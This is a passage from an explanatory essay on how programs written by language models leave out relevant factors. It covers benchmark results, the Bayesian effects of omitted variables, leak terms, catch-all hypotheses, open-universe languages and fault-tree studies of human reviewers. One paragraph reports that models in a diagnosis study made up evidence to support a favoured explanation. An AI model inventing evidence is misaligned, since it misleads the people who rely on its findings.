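| Systematic search, 10 steps deep | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

The arithmetic problems have three or four variables on average, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. Everyday situations have many more than four possible factors, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how models handle them. The models also tended to do better with equations than with words. Li and colleagues suggest this is because symbols make it easier to trace what depends on what. Writing out the dependencies, as the Model Synthesis Architecture does before it writes a program, may help for the same reason.

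A model that can solve a complete problem may still fail to identify which missing value it needs. To test this, the researchers put the missing value back and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On the logic problems, this barely changed how often models picked the right question. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 problems but picked the right question for only 27% of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers are "true" or "false" and a model can often guess correctly. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that almost never picked the right question, still solved a completed version of 1,101 of the problems.

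The planning problems are a better test because a whole plan is hard to guess. GPT-4o could solve a completed version of 2,275 of the 7,500 problems, and it picked the right question for 33% of these, compared with 24% of all 7,500. Being able to solve a problem helps, but GPT-4o still failed to pick the right question for about two-thirds of the problems it could solve.

The models were also poor at detecting that information was missing. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when they lacked information. Of the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" in 4.6% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. Detecting that a value was missing and identifying which one were only weakly related, with rank correlations between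 0.09 and 0.29.

For a probabilistic program, however, an unknown value is a minor problem. If the program has a variable for Elaine's oar and nobody knows whether the oar was old, the program averages over both possibilities. Leaving out the variable is more serious, because the program then can't take the oar into account. QuestBench can't test for this omission. Its options already name every variable that could be the answer, so a language model could get a perfect score without thinking of any factor itself.

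These scores will soon be out of date, if they aren't already. The experiments ended in March 2025, and a systematic search solves nearly all the problems, so models that reason for longer should do much better. A higher score would show that they had become better at searching a list of possible questions, but it would be little evidence of whether they think of relevant things that aren't on a list, such as oars.

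### Extra conditions and irrelevant facts

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, looked at what goes wrong when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 reason about the effects of actions. The test problems come from artificial planning domains, such as stacking blocks or moving crates between depots, and the prompts describe what each action requires and changes. The researchers found errors that correspond to the three classical problems of reasoning about action:

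- **Frame errors.** After an action, the model changes the state of an unrelated object, or fails to update an object that the action did affect.
- **Ramification errors.** The model misses an indirect effect. Someone lifts one block off another and puts it on the table, and the model doesn't register that the lower block now has nothing on top of it.
- **Qualification errors.** The model fails to see that an action's conditions are all met, or it adds conditions of its own and concludes that a possible action is impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding conditions.

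Their discussion gives examples of these errors rather than frequencies, so it doesn't tell us which type is the most common.

The frame errors are the least worrying for generated models. They seem to be mostly mistakes in keeping track of the state, and Wu and Liu often reduced errors by having the language model process one action at a time and write out the full state after each. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.5% to 91.3% on questions about the effects of actions in one domain, but it didn't always help, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes got worse. Ordinary code keeps track of the state automatically, but somebody still has to write any indirect effects into the program.

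The extra conditions are the clearest case here of a model including something it should have left out, but they count as errors only because the prompt describes a closed world. If the rules require that a block be clear before anyone picks it up, a language model that adds that the block must not be too heavy has broken the rules of the puzzle. In a real warehouse, the same condition might be the most useful part of its answer. The solver in McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle made the same kind of mistake when he raised objections about leaks and sea monsters. A language model that has learned to stop adding conditions in such puzzles may wrongly leave them out in open situations.

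A language model can also invent facts. In *Graph of States*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as medical diagnosis, in which a system has to gather evidence as it goes. They report that models using common step-by-step reasoning methods sometimes made up evidence to support a favoured explanation. Others stopped once they found a superficial symptom, without looking for its underlying cause. Both mistakes can occur in one investigation, where invented evidence can make an incomplete search look finished. Luo and colleagues identified these failures to motivate their own system, which keeps an explicit record of hypotheses and evidence.

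Irrelevant facts in the question itself are easiest to study in arithmetic. GSM-Plus, a collection from 2024, includes problems with one added fact that has no bearing on the answer. A model that uses the extra number in its calculation has clearly included a factor that doesn't matter. QuestBench takes its arithmetic problems from GSM-Plus, but Li and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts, so the high arithmetic scores above don't show that the models can ignore them.

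*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) includes a small benchmark that is the closest thing to a test of both omissions and wrong inclusions in everyday situations. The language model plays a city guide and is given ten facts about the city, including that a car has broken down, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. Oka then adds that a path near a café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the late trains relevant.

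Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models or model versions. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60 points, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small open models scored between 0 and 28. She concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to deal with the frame problem.

The scores can't support much of that conclusion. The only scenario has no map, so nobody can tell whether the unstable building is near the route to the library. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and gave up to ten points on each of six criteria. Only one criterion was selecting the relevant information, and another was the clarity of the explanation. A fluent answer can therefore score well even if it picks the wrong facts, and the total doesn't show whether a model left out relevant facts or included irrelevant ones. The prompt also lists all ten facts, so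 the guide never has to think of something unmentioned, such as whether the library is open.

### Who sets the answer key

Scoring a model's choice of factors requires deciding which factors are correct. In QuestBench's logic and planning problems, a computer can work this out from the rules, because nothing outside the rules matters. For the arithmetic problems, Li and colleagues had people translate each problem into equations and discarded any that these people read differently from the original writers. This makes the test clean by removing problems where the correct set of factors is debatable.

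The answer key can be wrong even in a closed world. Wu and Liu found so many labelling errors in one of their planning benchmarks that they suspect a systematic problem. They corrected the errors they found but lacked the resources to check every item.

In an open situation, there is no complete list of relevant variables to check a model's answers against. The causal graphs used by Sheth and colleagues contain only the variables their builders chose for some purpose, and the lung-cancer graph has just five. When the deleted variable was smoking status, one model suggested smoking, alcohol, exposure to radiation, poor diet and genetic predisposition. "Smoking" matched the deleted variable well. "Exposure to radiation" scored 0.22 and "genetic predisposition" 0.17 because they differ from smoking, although both affect the risk of lung cancer. Nobody asked whether the graph should contain them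 as well. Experts also disagree about such graphs. Five specialists each drew a different graph for Alzheimer's disease, and the final version keeps only the arrows they could agree on.

An incomplete answer key affects both kinds of score. For example, eight factors might noticeably change the prediction for a boat race, but the key lists only five of them. Two language models each propose six factors, including the same four from the key. The first model's other two are real factors that the key's author missed, while the second model's are shirt colour and the day of the week.

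| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key's factors found | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of proposals that are in the key | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Share of the real factors found | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Share of proposals that really matter | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The benchmark would give both models the same score, although one included relevant proposals that the key's author missed and the other added only trivial ones. If the benchmark penalises every proposal outside the key, model builders will also have an incentive to stop their systems from suggesting anything the author hadn't thought of.

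Asking more people to contribute to the key would make it longer and would probably fill gaps left by individual contributors, but it would help less with factors that almost everybody overlooks.

An answer key also has to be specific to a question, since Mary's lost gloves stop mattering once she tells us that she is going cycling. A causal graph shows which variables affect which in general, so a score based on it treats every deleted variable alike, even those that would have barely changed the answer. Sheth and colleagues estimated how strongly some intermediate variables carry a cause's effect, but they used the estimates to decide the order in which models should look for those variables, not to weight the scores.

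Even an incomplete answer key can reveal a real omission, when a language model fails to propose a listed factor that everyone agrees matters. The older models certainly had such omissions. But a model with a perfect score may still have missed factors that its examiners didn't think of.

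## How an omitted factor closes the model

When a program leaves out a factor, its answers still depend on an assumption about that factor. For example, a boat-race program without a variable for injuries gives the answers that would be right if every athlete were healthy.

### Assumptions without a line of code

A program can treat a factor without a variable in four ways:

| Assumption | Example | What follows |
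|---|---|---|
| The factor is absent | No variable for injuries | Every athlete is healthy in every race |
| The factor is constant | One strength per athlete | Nobody tires, improves or gets hurt |
| The factor has no effect | No variable for wind | The prediction is the same in a calm and in a storm |
| A chosen number includes the factor | A strong rower beats a weak one with probability 0.9 | Illness, bad steering and all other bad luck together cost her one race in ten |

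Readers often can't tell from the code which assumption its writer made. Two writers could both type 0.9, one after allowing for illness and the other without having thought of it, and their programs would be identical.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how such simplifications can be legitimate. He distinguished the "grand world", which contains everything that could matter to a person, from the "small worlds" in which people reason. Each state of a small world stands for a group of grand-world states. For example, "Kai is strong" covers days when Kai has slept well, days when he has slept badly, and days when he is injured. Read in this way, a program without a variable for injuries still includes the cases where Kai is injured, grouped with those where he is healthy, and its probabilities should be averages over both.

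Savage also recognised that a small world can be internally consistent and still disagree with the grand world. An average can also be correct for one question and badly wrong for another, as when Kai races more than once.

### Values that never change

In the programs that Wong and colleagues printed, the language model defines strength and effort roughly like this:

```
strength = mem(function(athlete) { ... })
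effort   = mem(function(athlete, race) { ... })
```

In most probabilistic programming languages, a random function draws a new value on every call. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even f(1) = f(1) can then be false, because each side is a separate draw. Wrapping the function in `mem` stores the first draw for each set of arguments and reuses it on later calls.

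The program needs to remember each athlete's strength. Otherwise, Kai would have a new strength in every race, and we could learn nothing about his next result from his past ones. But a quantity can change only with the arguments in its brackets. Strength depends only on the athlete, so Kai is as strong in his tenth race as in his first. Effort also depends on the race, so it can vary, but for an athlete of known strength, low effort in one race does not make low effort in the next any more likely.

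An injury fits neither pattern, because it starts at some point and then lasts. Fatigue, practice and wear on a boat also change over time and carry over from race to race. To represent any of them, the writer has to add code that links each race to the ones before it.

In the first experiment by Wong and colleagues, the text stated that strength stays constant throughout a tournament, so a line of code that fixed strength was correct. Few everyday descriptions include such a statement. Without one, the same line of code is a guess that nothing relevant changes between races, though it looks like a technical detail.

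### Kai's losses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kai is strong or weak with equal probability. He loses a race with probability 0.2 if he is strong and 0.7 if he is weak. If these are the only variables and Kai loses $n$ races in a row, then

$$P(\text{strong} \mid n \text{ losses}) = \frac{0.2^n}{0.2^n + 0.7^n}$$

After three losses, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.343), or 2.3%.

Now add a variable for an injury. It has a prior probability of 0.1, lasts through all the races, and makes the probability of losing 0.9 whether Kai is strong or weak. There are now four cases instead of two, and "strong" includes both a healthy and an injured Kai:

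$$P(\text{strong} \mid n \text{ losses}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2^n + 0.1 \times 0.9^n}{0.9 \times 0.2^n + 0.9 \times 0.7^n + 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^n}$$

After three losses, this is 0.0801 / 0.4617, or 17.3%. The two models then move further apart:

| Losses in a row | Strong, in the model without injury | Strong, in the model with injury | Injured, in the model with injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
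| 1 | 22.2% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 17.3% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 22.0% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 36.6% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 0.000000001% | 48.6% | 97.1% |

In the model without injury, each of the ten losses multiplies the odds that Kai is strong by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, because the model treats every race as an independent test of his strength. But if one injury caused all ten losses, they are closer to a single piece of evidence repeated ten times.

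When the model includes injury, repeated losses can point to injury instead of weakness. An injured Kai loses with probability 0.9 and a healthy, weak Kai with probability 0.7, so each loss multiplies the odds of injury over healthy weakness by about 1.29. The first losses mainly lower the probability that Kai is strong. As losses accumulate, injury becomes the better explanation, and an injured athlete's losses carry no information about how strong he is when healthy. The probability that Kai is strong therefore falls to 17.3% and then rises back towards 50%.

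More data can correct a bad prior if the right explanation is among the model's hypotheses. If it is not, more data usually makes the model more confident in whichever hypothesis fits best. "Weak" fits a run of losses much better than "strong" does, even when both are wrong. By the measure Icard and Goodman use, the information lost by leaving out the injury rises from 0.31 bits after three losses to 5.7 bits after ten.

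How much the omission matters depends on the question. After ten losses, the model without injury gives Kai a 70% chance of losing the next race, and the model with injury gives 85%, so both predict a loss. But suppose you are deciding whether to recruit him for next season, when any injury will have healed. The first model still gives him a 70% chance of losing a race, while the second gives 52%.

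The extra variable does little harm when Kai is healthy. A weak, healthy athlete loses seven races out of ten on average. If that had been Kai's record, the probability that he is strong would be 0.3% in the first model and 2.6% in the second, so he would almost certainly be weak under either model.

### Low probability and zero probability

Leaving out an unlikely exception gives it a probability of zero, which cannot grow the way a very low probability can. For a single race, the difference is often too small to notice.

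Suppose only one athlete in 1,000 has such an injury. After ten losses, the probability that Kai is injured is 2.4%. After 20 it is 23%, and after 30 it is 79%. Even with a very low prior, the injury becomes probable if Kai keeps losing. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of losses. A model without a variable for the injury gives the same answers as a model in which the injury has a prior of zero.

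The zero isn't written anywhere in the program, so someone reading the code can't see it. If you query whether Kai is injured, you get an error about an undefined name, not the answer "no".

Researchers have proposed several ways to leave room in a model for factors that nobody has listed. The ones below come from research on hand-written models and on rational belief, which does not test them on programs that language models write for everyday situations.

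### Leak terms

The simplest is a leak term, like the 0.05 that stood for unnamed causes in the example of Mary's gloves. With $\theta_i$ for the weight of cause $i$ and $\beta$ for the leak, the formula that Icard and Goodman use is

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - \beta) \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - \theta_i)$$

The product is the probability that every named cause fails to produce the effect. Multiplying it by $1 - \beta$ gives the probability that the unnamed causes fail too.

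A leak can repair an omission completely. In the earlier example, an effect had two causes, with weights of 0.9 and 0.3. When the second cause was omitted, the model gave a probability of 1 that the first was present, instead of the correct 0.76. Adding a leak of 0.05 lowers that probability to 0.95, and a leak of 0.3 lowers it to the correct 0.76.

The leak is hard to choose because it has to equal the combined strength of all the causes the writer has not thought of. With enough data, one can estimate it by counting how often the effect occurs when none of the named causes is present. Such data usually don't exist for a single everyday situation, so the language model has to guess.

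Even a well-chosen leak normally acts on each event separately. Suppose Kai's program omits lasting injury but gives each race a separate 10% chance that something unnamed goes wrong and raises his probability of losing to 0.9. His overall probability of losing a race is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if he is strong, and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72 if he is weak. These are the correct averages for one race, and after one loss the probability that he is strong is 27.3%, the same as in the model with injury.

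But after three losses, this program gives 5.0% instead of 17.3%, and after ten it gives 0.005% instead of 37%. Ten separate accidents in ten races are extremely unlikely, so the program attributes the losses to weakness. This small world has the right averages for one race but not for several.

A better version would draw the unnamed trouble once for each athlete and keep it:

```
something_wrong = mem(function(athlete) { return flip(0.1) })
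```

If this variable has the same effect on his results as the injury, it gives exactly the same answers, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the word "injury". So a writer can allow for a lasting problem without knowing what it is, and it would be easy to ask a language model to include such a variable in every program about repeated events.

The writer still has to decide what the trouble affects and how long it lasts. A variable for each athlete does not cover a sheltered lane, which helps whoever rows in it, or a strong wind that affects everyone for one afternoon. A hidden cause could affect any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of ten races. An unnamed variable is also hard to connect to new information. If somebody reports that Kai was limping, the program needs another line linking the limp to `something_wrong`.

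### Catch-all hypotheses

A catch-all hypothesis is true when all the seriously proposed hypotheses are false. Abner Shimony, a philosopher of science, introduced the idea in 1970. For Kai, the named hypotheses could be "strong and racing normally" and "weak and racing normally", each with a prior probability of 0.45. The catch-all, "something else is going on", would get the remaining 0.1.

Let $H_1, \dots, H_k$ be the named hypotheses, $H_c$ the catch-all and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' rule for any named hypothesis is then

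$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j) + P(E \mid H_c)\,P(H_c)}$$

We know every number in this formula except $P(E \mid H_c)$, the probability of the evidence if none of the named hypotheses is true. It is an average over all the hypotheses $H_m$ that the catch-all contains:

$$P(E \mid H_c) = \sum_m P(E \mid H_m)\,P(H_m \mid H_c)$$

To calculate the probability of ten losses given "something else", we would need a list of the hypotheses that nobody has thought of. "Something else" might be an injury, which would make ten losses likely, or a faster boat, which would make them unlikely. Without the list, this probability is undefined, and because it is in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, the posterior probabilities of the named hypotheses are undefined too.

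You can still compare named hypotheses with each other, since their probabilities have the same denominator. After ten losses, "weak and racing normally" is about 276,000 times as probable as "strong and racing normally", whatever the catch-all contains. This ratio is useful for choosing between those two hypotheses, but you can't tell from it how likely either is to be true.

The unknown number must lie between 0 and 1, so we can also calculate the range of possible answers. After three losses, the probability of "weak and racing normally" is between 60% and 98%. After ten, it is between 11% and almost 100%, whereas the closed model gives near-certainty. The range widens because neither named hypothesis predicts ten losses in a row well, so an unnamed one that does could take more of the probability.

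Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, include a catch-all hypothesis in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They reject the standard assumption that the correct hypothesis is already under consideration, and they describe the catch-all with sets of probability assignments instead of a single one. This avoids inventing a precise number, but a range from 11% to almost 100% does not help much in choosing a team.

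A program that returns samples must give the catch-all, "anything could happen", some probability of a loss in each race. If it uses a coin flip, the obvious choice, ten straight losses have probability 0.001, compared with 0.028 for a weak and healthy Kai. The catch-all's probability therefore falls from 10% to 0.8% after ten losses, even if the true explanation is an injury. If the writer instead gives the catch-all a loss probability of 0.9, its probability rises to 73%, but the writer has then described something very like an injury. A catch-all gains from surprising evidence only if it predicts that evidence better than the named hypotheses do, so the writer needs some idea of what it contains.

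### Unknown objects of known kinds

Some probabilistic languages allow for objects that nobody has listed. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives an example with two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. In a database with a closed universe, these facts imply that Bill has exactly two children. In an open universe, they imply only that he has at least one, since "William" and "Junior" might be the same person, and he could have any number of others who aren't listed.

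BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, is a language for such open universes. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, introduced it for situations in which one doesn't know how many objects there are or which descriptions refer to the same one. A BLOG program contains number statements, which give a distribution over how many objects of a certain type exist. Ferris, in *BLOG*, a set of class slides about the paper, presents the standard example of an urn with an unknown number of balls. Somebody draws a ball, looks at its colour, which they misjudge with probability 0.2, and puts it back. In simplified form, the program is:

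```
type Ball, Draw, Color
guaranteed Color: Blue, Green

number of Balls ~ Poisson(6)
TrueColor(ball) ~ Blue or Green, with probability 0.5 each
BallDrawn(draw) ~ any ball in the urn, equally likely
ObsColor(draw)  ~ the true colour with probability 0.8,
                  otherwise the other colour
```

Suppose ten draws all look blue. This is about twice as probable with one ball in the urn as with two, and 55 times as probable as with a very large number of balls, about half of which would be green. The program can therefore infer from the colours alone that the urn probably contains few balls.

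The number statement can itself close the model. Under a Poisson distribution, every number of balls has some probability, however small. *Swift* (2016), a paper on faster inference for BLOG, gives the urn between 1 and 20 balls, with each number equally likely, so a 21st ball has probability zero.

The colours are a more serious limit. The program contains only blue and green, so no number of draws can reveal a red ball in the urn. The program also can't represent the possibility that the person drawing is peeking and choosing blue balls on purpose, because it has types for balls, draws and colours but none for motives.

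This limit holds for open-universe languages in general. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) credits BLOG with dropping the closed-world assumption, but uses the term only to mean that all objects are known in advance. BLOG keeps most of a much broader assumption, that whatever a program doesn't mention is absent or has no effect. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) likewise defines an open universe by the possible worlds in the model's vocabulary. In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025), the reasoner adds a few generic names to its existing constants so that it can reason about unnamed objects, but these objects can only have properties and relations that the knowledge base already mentions.

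An open-universe model can allow hundreds of millions of possible worlds and still omit an obvious alternative cause. *Unifying Logic and Probability* describes a model in which either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. There are at most three geological regions, each with up to four houses. Within these limits, the model allows 317,680,374 worlds with a probability above zero. None of them contains a cat that has set off an alarm, because the model's vocabulary has no word for a cat.

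This approach can work very well when the relevant kinds are known. The same article describes NET-VISA, a system that searches seismic data for earthquakes and nuclear tests. The number of events is unknown, and about 90% of the detections it receives are false alarms. Of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% and NET-VISA missed 11.1%. NET-VISA also has a form of leak term, a separate false-alarm rate for each measuring station, which accounts for false alarms without specifying their causes. Seismologists had plenty of data and a century of research on these events, while a language model writing a program about tomorrow's boat race has neither.

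Reasoning about unknown objects can even lead to discoveries. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from observations of Uranus before anyone had identified Neptune as a planet, but they already had the concept of a planet and a theory of how one planet's gravity affects another. Similarly, to infer an injury from Kai's losses, a BLOG program would need a type for injuries and a rule for what they do. It could then work out how many injuries he is likely to have. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) describes a further restriction: one can ask whether some unknown object has a property, but not about a specific unknown object.

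Adding objects can also do harm. In Markov logic networks, another popular way of combining logic with probability, irrelevant objects can change an answer by an arbitrary amount. *Unifying Logic and Probability* explains that open-universe models avoid this by treating which objects exist separately from what they are like.

Learning new predicates and functions from data was much harder, and the article reports that little was known about how to do it in a reasonable amount of computing time. A language model can instead extend the vocabulary from general knowledge, proposing "injury" without discovering the concept in Kai's results. An open-universe program can then handle any number of injuries, but only if the language model has included injury in the vocabulary.

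### Growing awareness

Theories of growing awareness deal with what should happen to existing probabilities once someone has thought of a new factor, rather than trying to cover unknown factors in advance. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case because it never adds a possibility. It only removes possibilities that conflict with the evidence and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain.

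The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the ratios should also stay the same when a person becomes aware of new possibilities. They called this reverse Bayesianism. Suppose Kai has lost ten races and somebody mentions for the first time that he could be injured. Some probability has to move to the injury, but "weak and healthy" should remain about 276,000 times as probable as "strong and healthy", because learning that injuries are possible doesn't favour either one over the other.

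The model that includes injury follows this rule exactly, yet the probability that Kai is strong rises from 0.0004% to 37%. Almost all of that 37% is the probability that Kai is both strong and injured, a possibility the old model did not include.

The result depends on what the old possibilities were. If they were "strong and healthy" and "weak and healthy", the discovery adds new cases beside them. If they were just "strong" and "weak", it splits each into a healthy and an injured part. Karni and Vierø's theory also covers discoveries that split old possibilities, and the ratio then holds between the whole groups. Kai's probability of being strong would then stay at 0.0004%, which is clearly wrong if the old figure assumed that he was healthy. A variable named `strong` could mean either, so someone has to decide whether the program's loss probability of 0.2 was meant for healthy athletes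 only or as an average over all athletes.

Keeping the ratios also doesn't determine how much probability to give the new factor. Suppose we give the injury 10%. If this is the probability before we account for the ten losses, they raise it to 73%, and Kai is strong with probability 37%. If it is the probability after we account for them, he is strong with probability 5%, because an injured Kai is equally likely to be strong or weak. The choice between them depends on whether evidence we already had should count in favour of a hypothesis we have only just thought of.

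Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Wenmackers and Romeijn address. In their account, a new theory splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. They add a second updating rule for this step, alongside Bayes' rule, and it too preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their proposal gives up an important guarantee. In standard Bayesian inference, if the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, the predictions eventually come to agree with it. When hypotheses can be added later, an endless stream of false ones, each invented to fit all the data so far, could prevent this. The paper repairs the problem by giving a new hypothesis no advantage for predicting data that arrived before it. In Kai's case, this would leave the probability of an injury at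 10% after ten losses, and only later races could change it.

This precaution matters for language models because they can produce a plausible explanation for almost any run of results. If you ask one why Kai lost ten races, it might suggest an injury, a family crisis, a damaged hull and a bribe, and each would fit the losses well. AutoToM, which adds variables when its answer is too uncertain, computes each new answer from all the observations, so a variable added late gets full credit for explaining earlier observations.

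For Kai's injury, however, the strict rule discards good evidence. The 10% is an estimate of how often athletes are injured, and someone could have made it before his first race, so it seems reasonable to count the ten losses as evidence of an injury. This would seem much less reasonable if the language model had chosen both the explanation and its prior probability after seeing the results.

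## Finding omissions by reading and comparing generated models

An overseer can look for omissions in a generated model by reading its code, which is short and usually has readable variable names. However, people are bad at noticing what is missing, even on subjects they know well. The clearest evidence is a 1970s experiment about cars that won't start.

### A diagram with missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a starting failure into branches. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with more detailed causes under each, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays due to starting failure belonged to each branch.

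Some participants saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Removing a branch doesn't change how often batteries fail, so a consistent reader would move all the delays from the missing branches to "all other problems". The table gives the students' average estimates, in percent, from the researchers' later account in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

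| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches removed (29 students) | Other three removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
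| All other problems, for a consistent reader | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first shortened tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 points, but "all other problems" rose by only 6. In the second, they accounted for 53 points, and that category rose by 15. The rest of the probability went to the remaining branches. A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start, which is worse for an overseer than the first result.

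The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the first shortened tree and gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students with the same tree moved only 16%. The groups were small, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still did not adjust fully.

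Asking a reviewer how sure they are that nothing is missing won't help much either. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time.

None of these people read code, so the results carry over to generated models only by analogy. The diagram also had one advantage that most programs lack, a line for "all other problems" that reminded readers to think about them.

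### Why the missing branches get so little

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this kind of result by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a description $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

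$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

A general description tends to get less support than its parts get in total when they are listed separately. Suppose Kai has lost a race, and a reviewer gives "he is weak" a support of 6 and "some other reason" a support of 2 (the numbers are invented). The judged probability that he is weak is then 75%. Now someone replaces "some other reason" with an injury (2), an old oar (1), a headwind (1) and anything else (1). The alternatives now have a total support of 5, so the probability that he is weak falls to 55%, although nobody has learned anything new about the race.

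Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that spelling out a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that spelling out the alternative lowers it. The effect was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Since the fault-tree participants estimated frequencies, a reviewer who has to state a probability might do even worse.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a rival explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. In their five studies, judgements leaned towards equal shares. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. If the explanation is right, a reviewer's estimate of what is missing depends partly on how many causes are listed. The reviewer would start "something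 else" at 25% with three named causes and at 10% with nine.

But a tendency to give each branch an equal share can't fully explain the car experiment. In a tree with four branches, that tendency would pull "all other problems" from 46.8% down towards 25%, yet the students put it at 14.0%, and even the mechanics put it below 25%. They seem not to have thought of the causes that the diagram left out.

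*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested that explanation against two others: that readers trusted whoever drew the tree to include everything important, and that they were unsure which causes belonged to which branch. The main problem was that people did not think of the missing causes. Confusion about the categories added to the error in some cases, and misplaced trust explained none of it. A warning is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, because it can correct too much trust but does not bring a missing cause, such as an ignition fault, to mind.

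Icard and Goodman cite the car experiment as an example of people neglecting alternative causes, and they argue that this neglect can be a sensible way to save effort. Even if they are right, an overseer still has to find what the model neglects, and needs something to compare the model with to do so.

### Following a factor from the text to the code

The easiest comparison is between a generated model and its own drafts. The Model Synthesis Architecture produces notes in prose, then a dependency graph, then the program. An overseer can take each factor in the original text or the notes and look for it at every later stage. Here is how that might turn out for an invented canoe race:

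| Factor | Original text | Notes | Graph | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Yes | Yes | Yes | Affects speed |
| Old oar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a variable, but nothing depends on it |
| Tiredness after an earlier race | No | Yes | Yes | No variable |
| Headwind | Yes | No | No | No variable |
| Sheltered lane | No | No | No | No variable |

Tracing finds the problems with the oar, the tiredness and the headwind. It can't find the sheltered lane, which nobody ever wrote down.

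A computer can do much of the work of comparing the graph with the code. It lists the variables that the program defines, works out which depend on which, and compares these dependencies with the arrows in the graph. It can also check whether a chain of dependencies links each variable to the question. No chain links the old oar to the question, even though the program runs. Comparing the text with the notes requires understanding both, but a language model could probably do it, since it is given everything it has to match.

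Checking for omissions is worthwhile even if the translation is good. Suppose the notes contain 12 factors, and each of the two later steps keeps each factor independently with probability 0.95. The chance that all 12 reach the code is $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%. On average, the program loses slightly more than one factor.

The overseer has to compare the meaning of a sentence with what the corresponding code computes, because the same word can mean different things in each. In the earlier example of Quinn, the newcomer to canoeing, the word "inexperienced" appeared in both the text and the code, but in the code it meant that Quinn was weak.

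It also helps to work back from the code to the text. Numbers with no source in the notes, such as the 0.05 and the 0.7 in the code for Kay's injury, are worth rechecking.

Wong and colleagues expect to need the graph less with language models trained specifically to write such programs, but an overseer has a reason to keep it. If a language model goes straight from a description to code, it leaves no notes that might mention tiredness, so the overseer can't tell whether it thought of tiredness and left it out of the program or never thought of it.

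### Lists made without seeing the model

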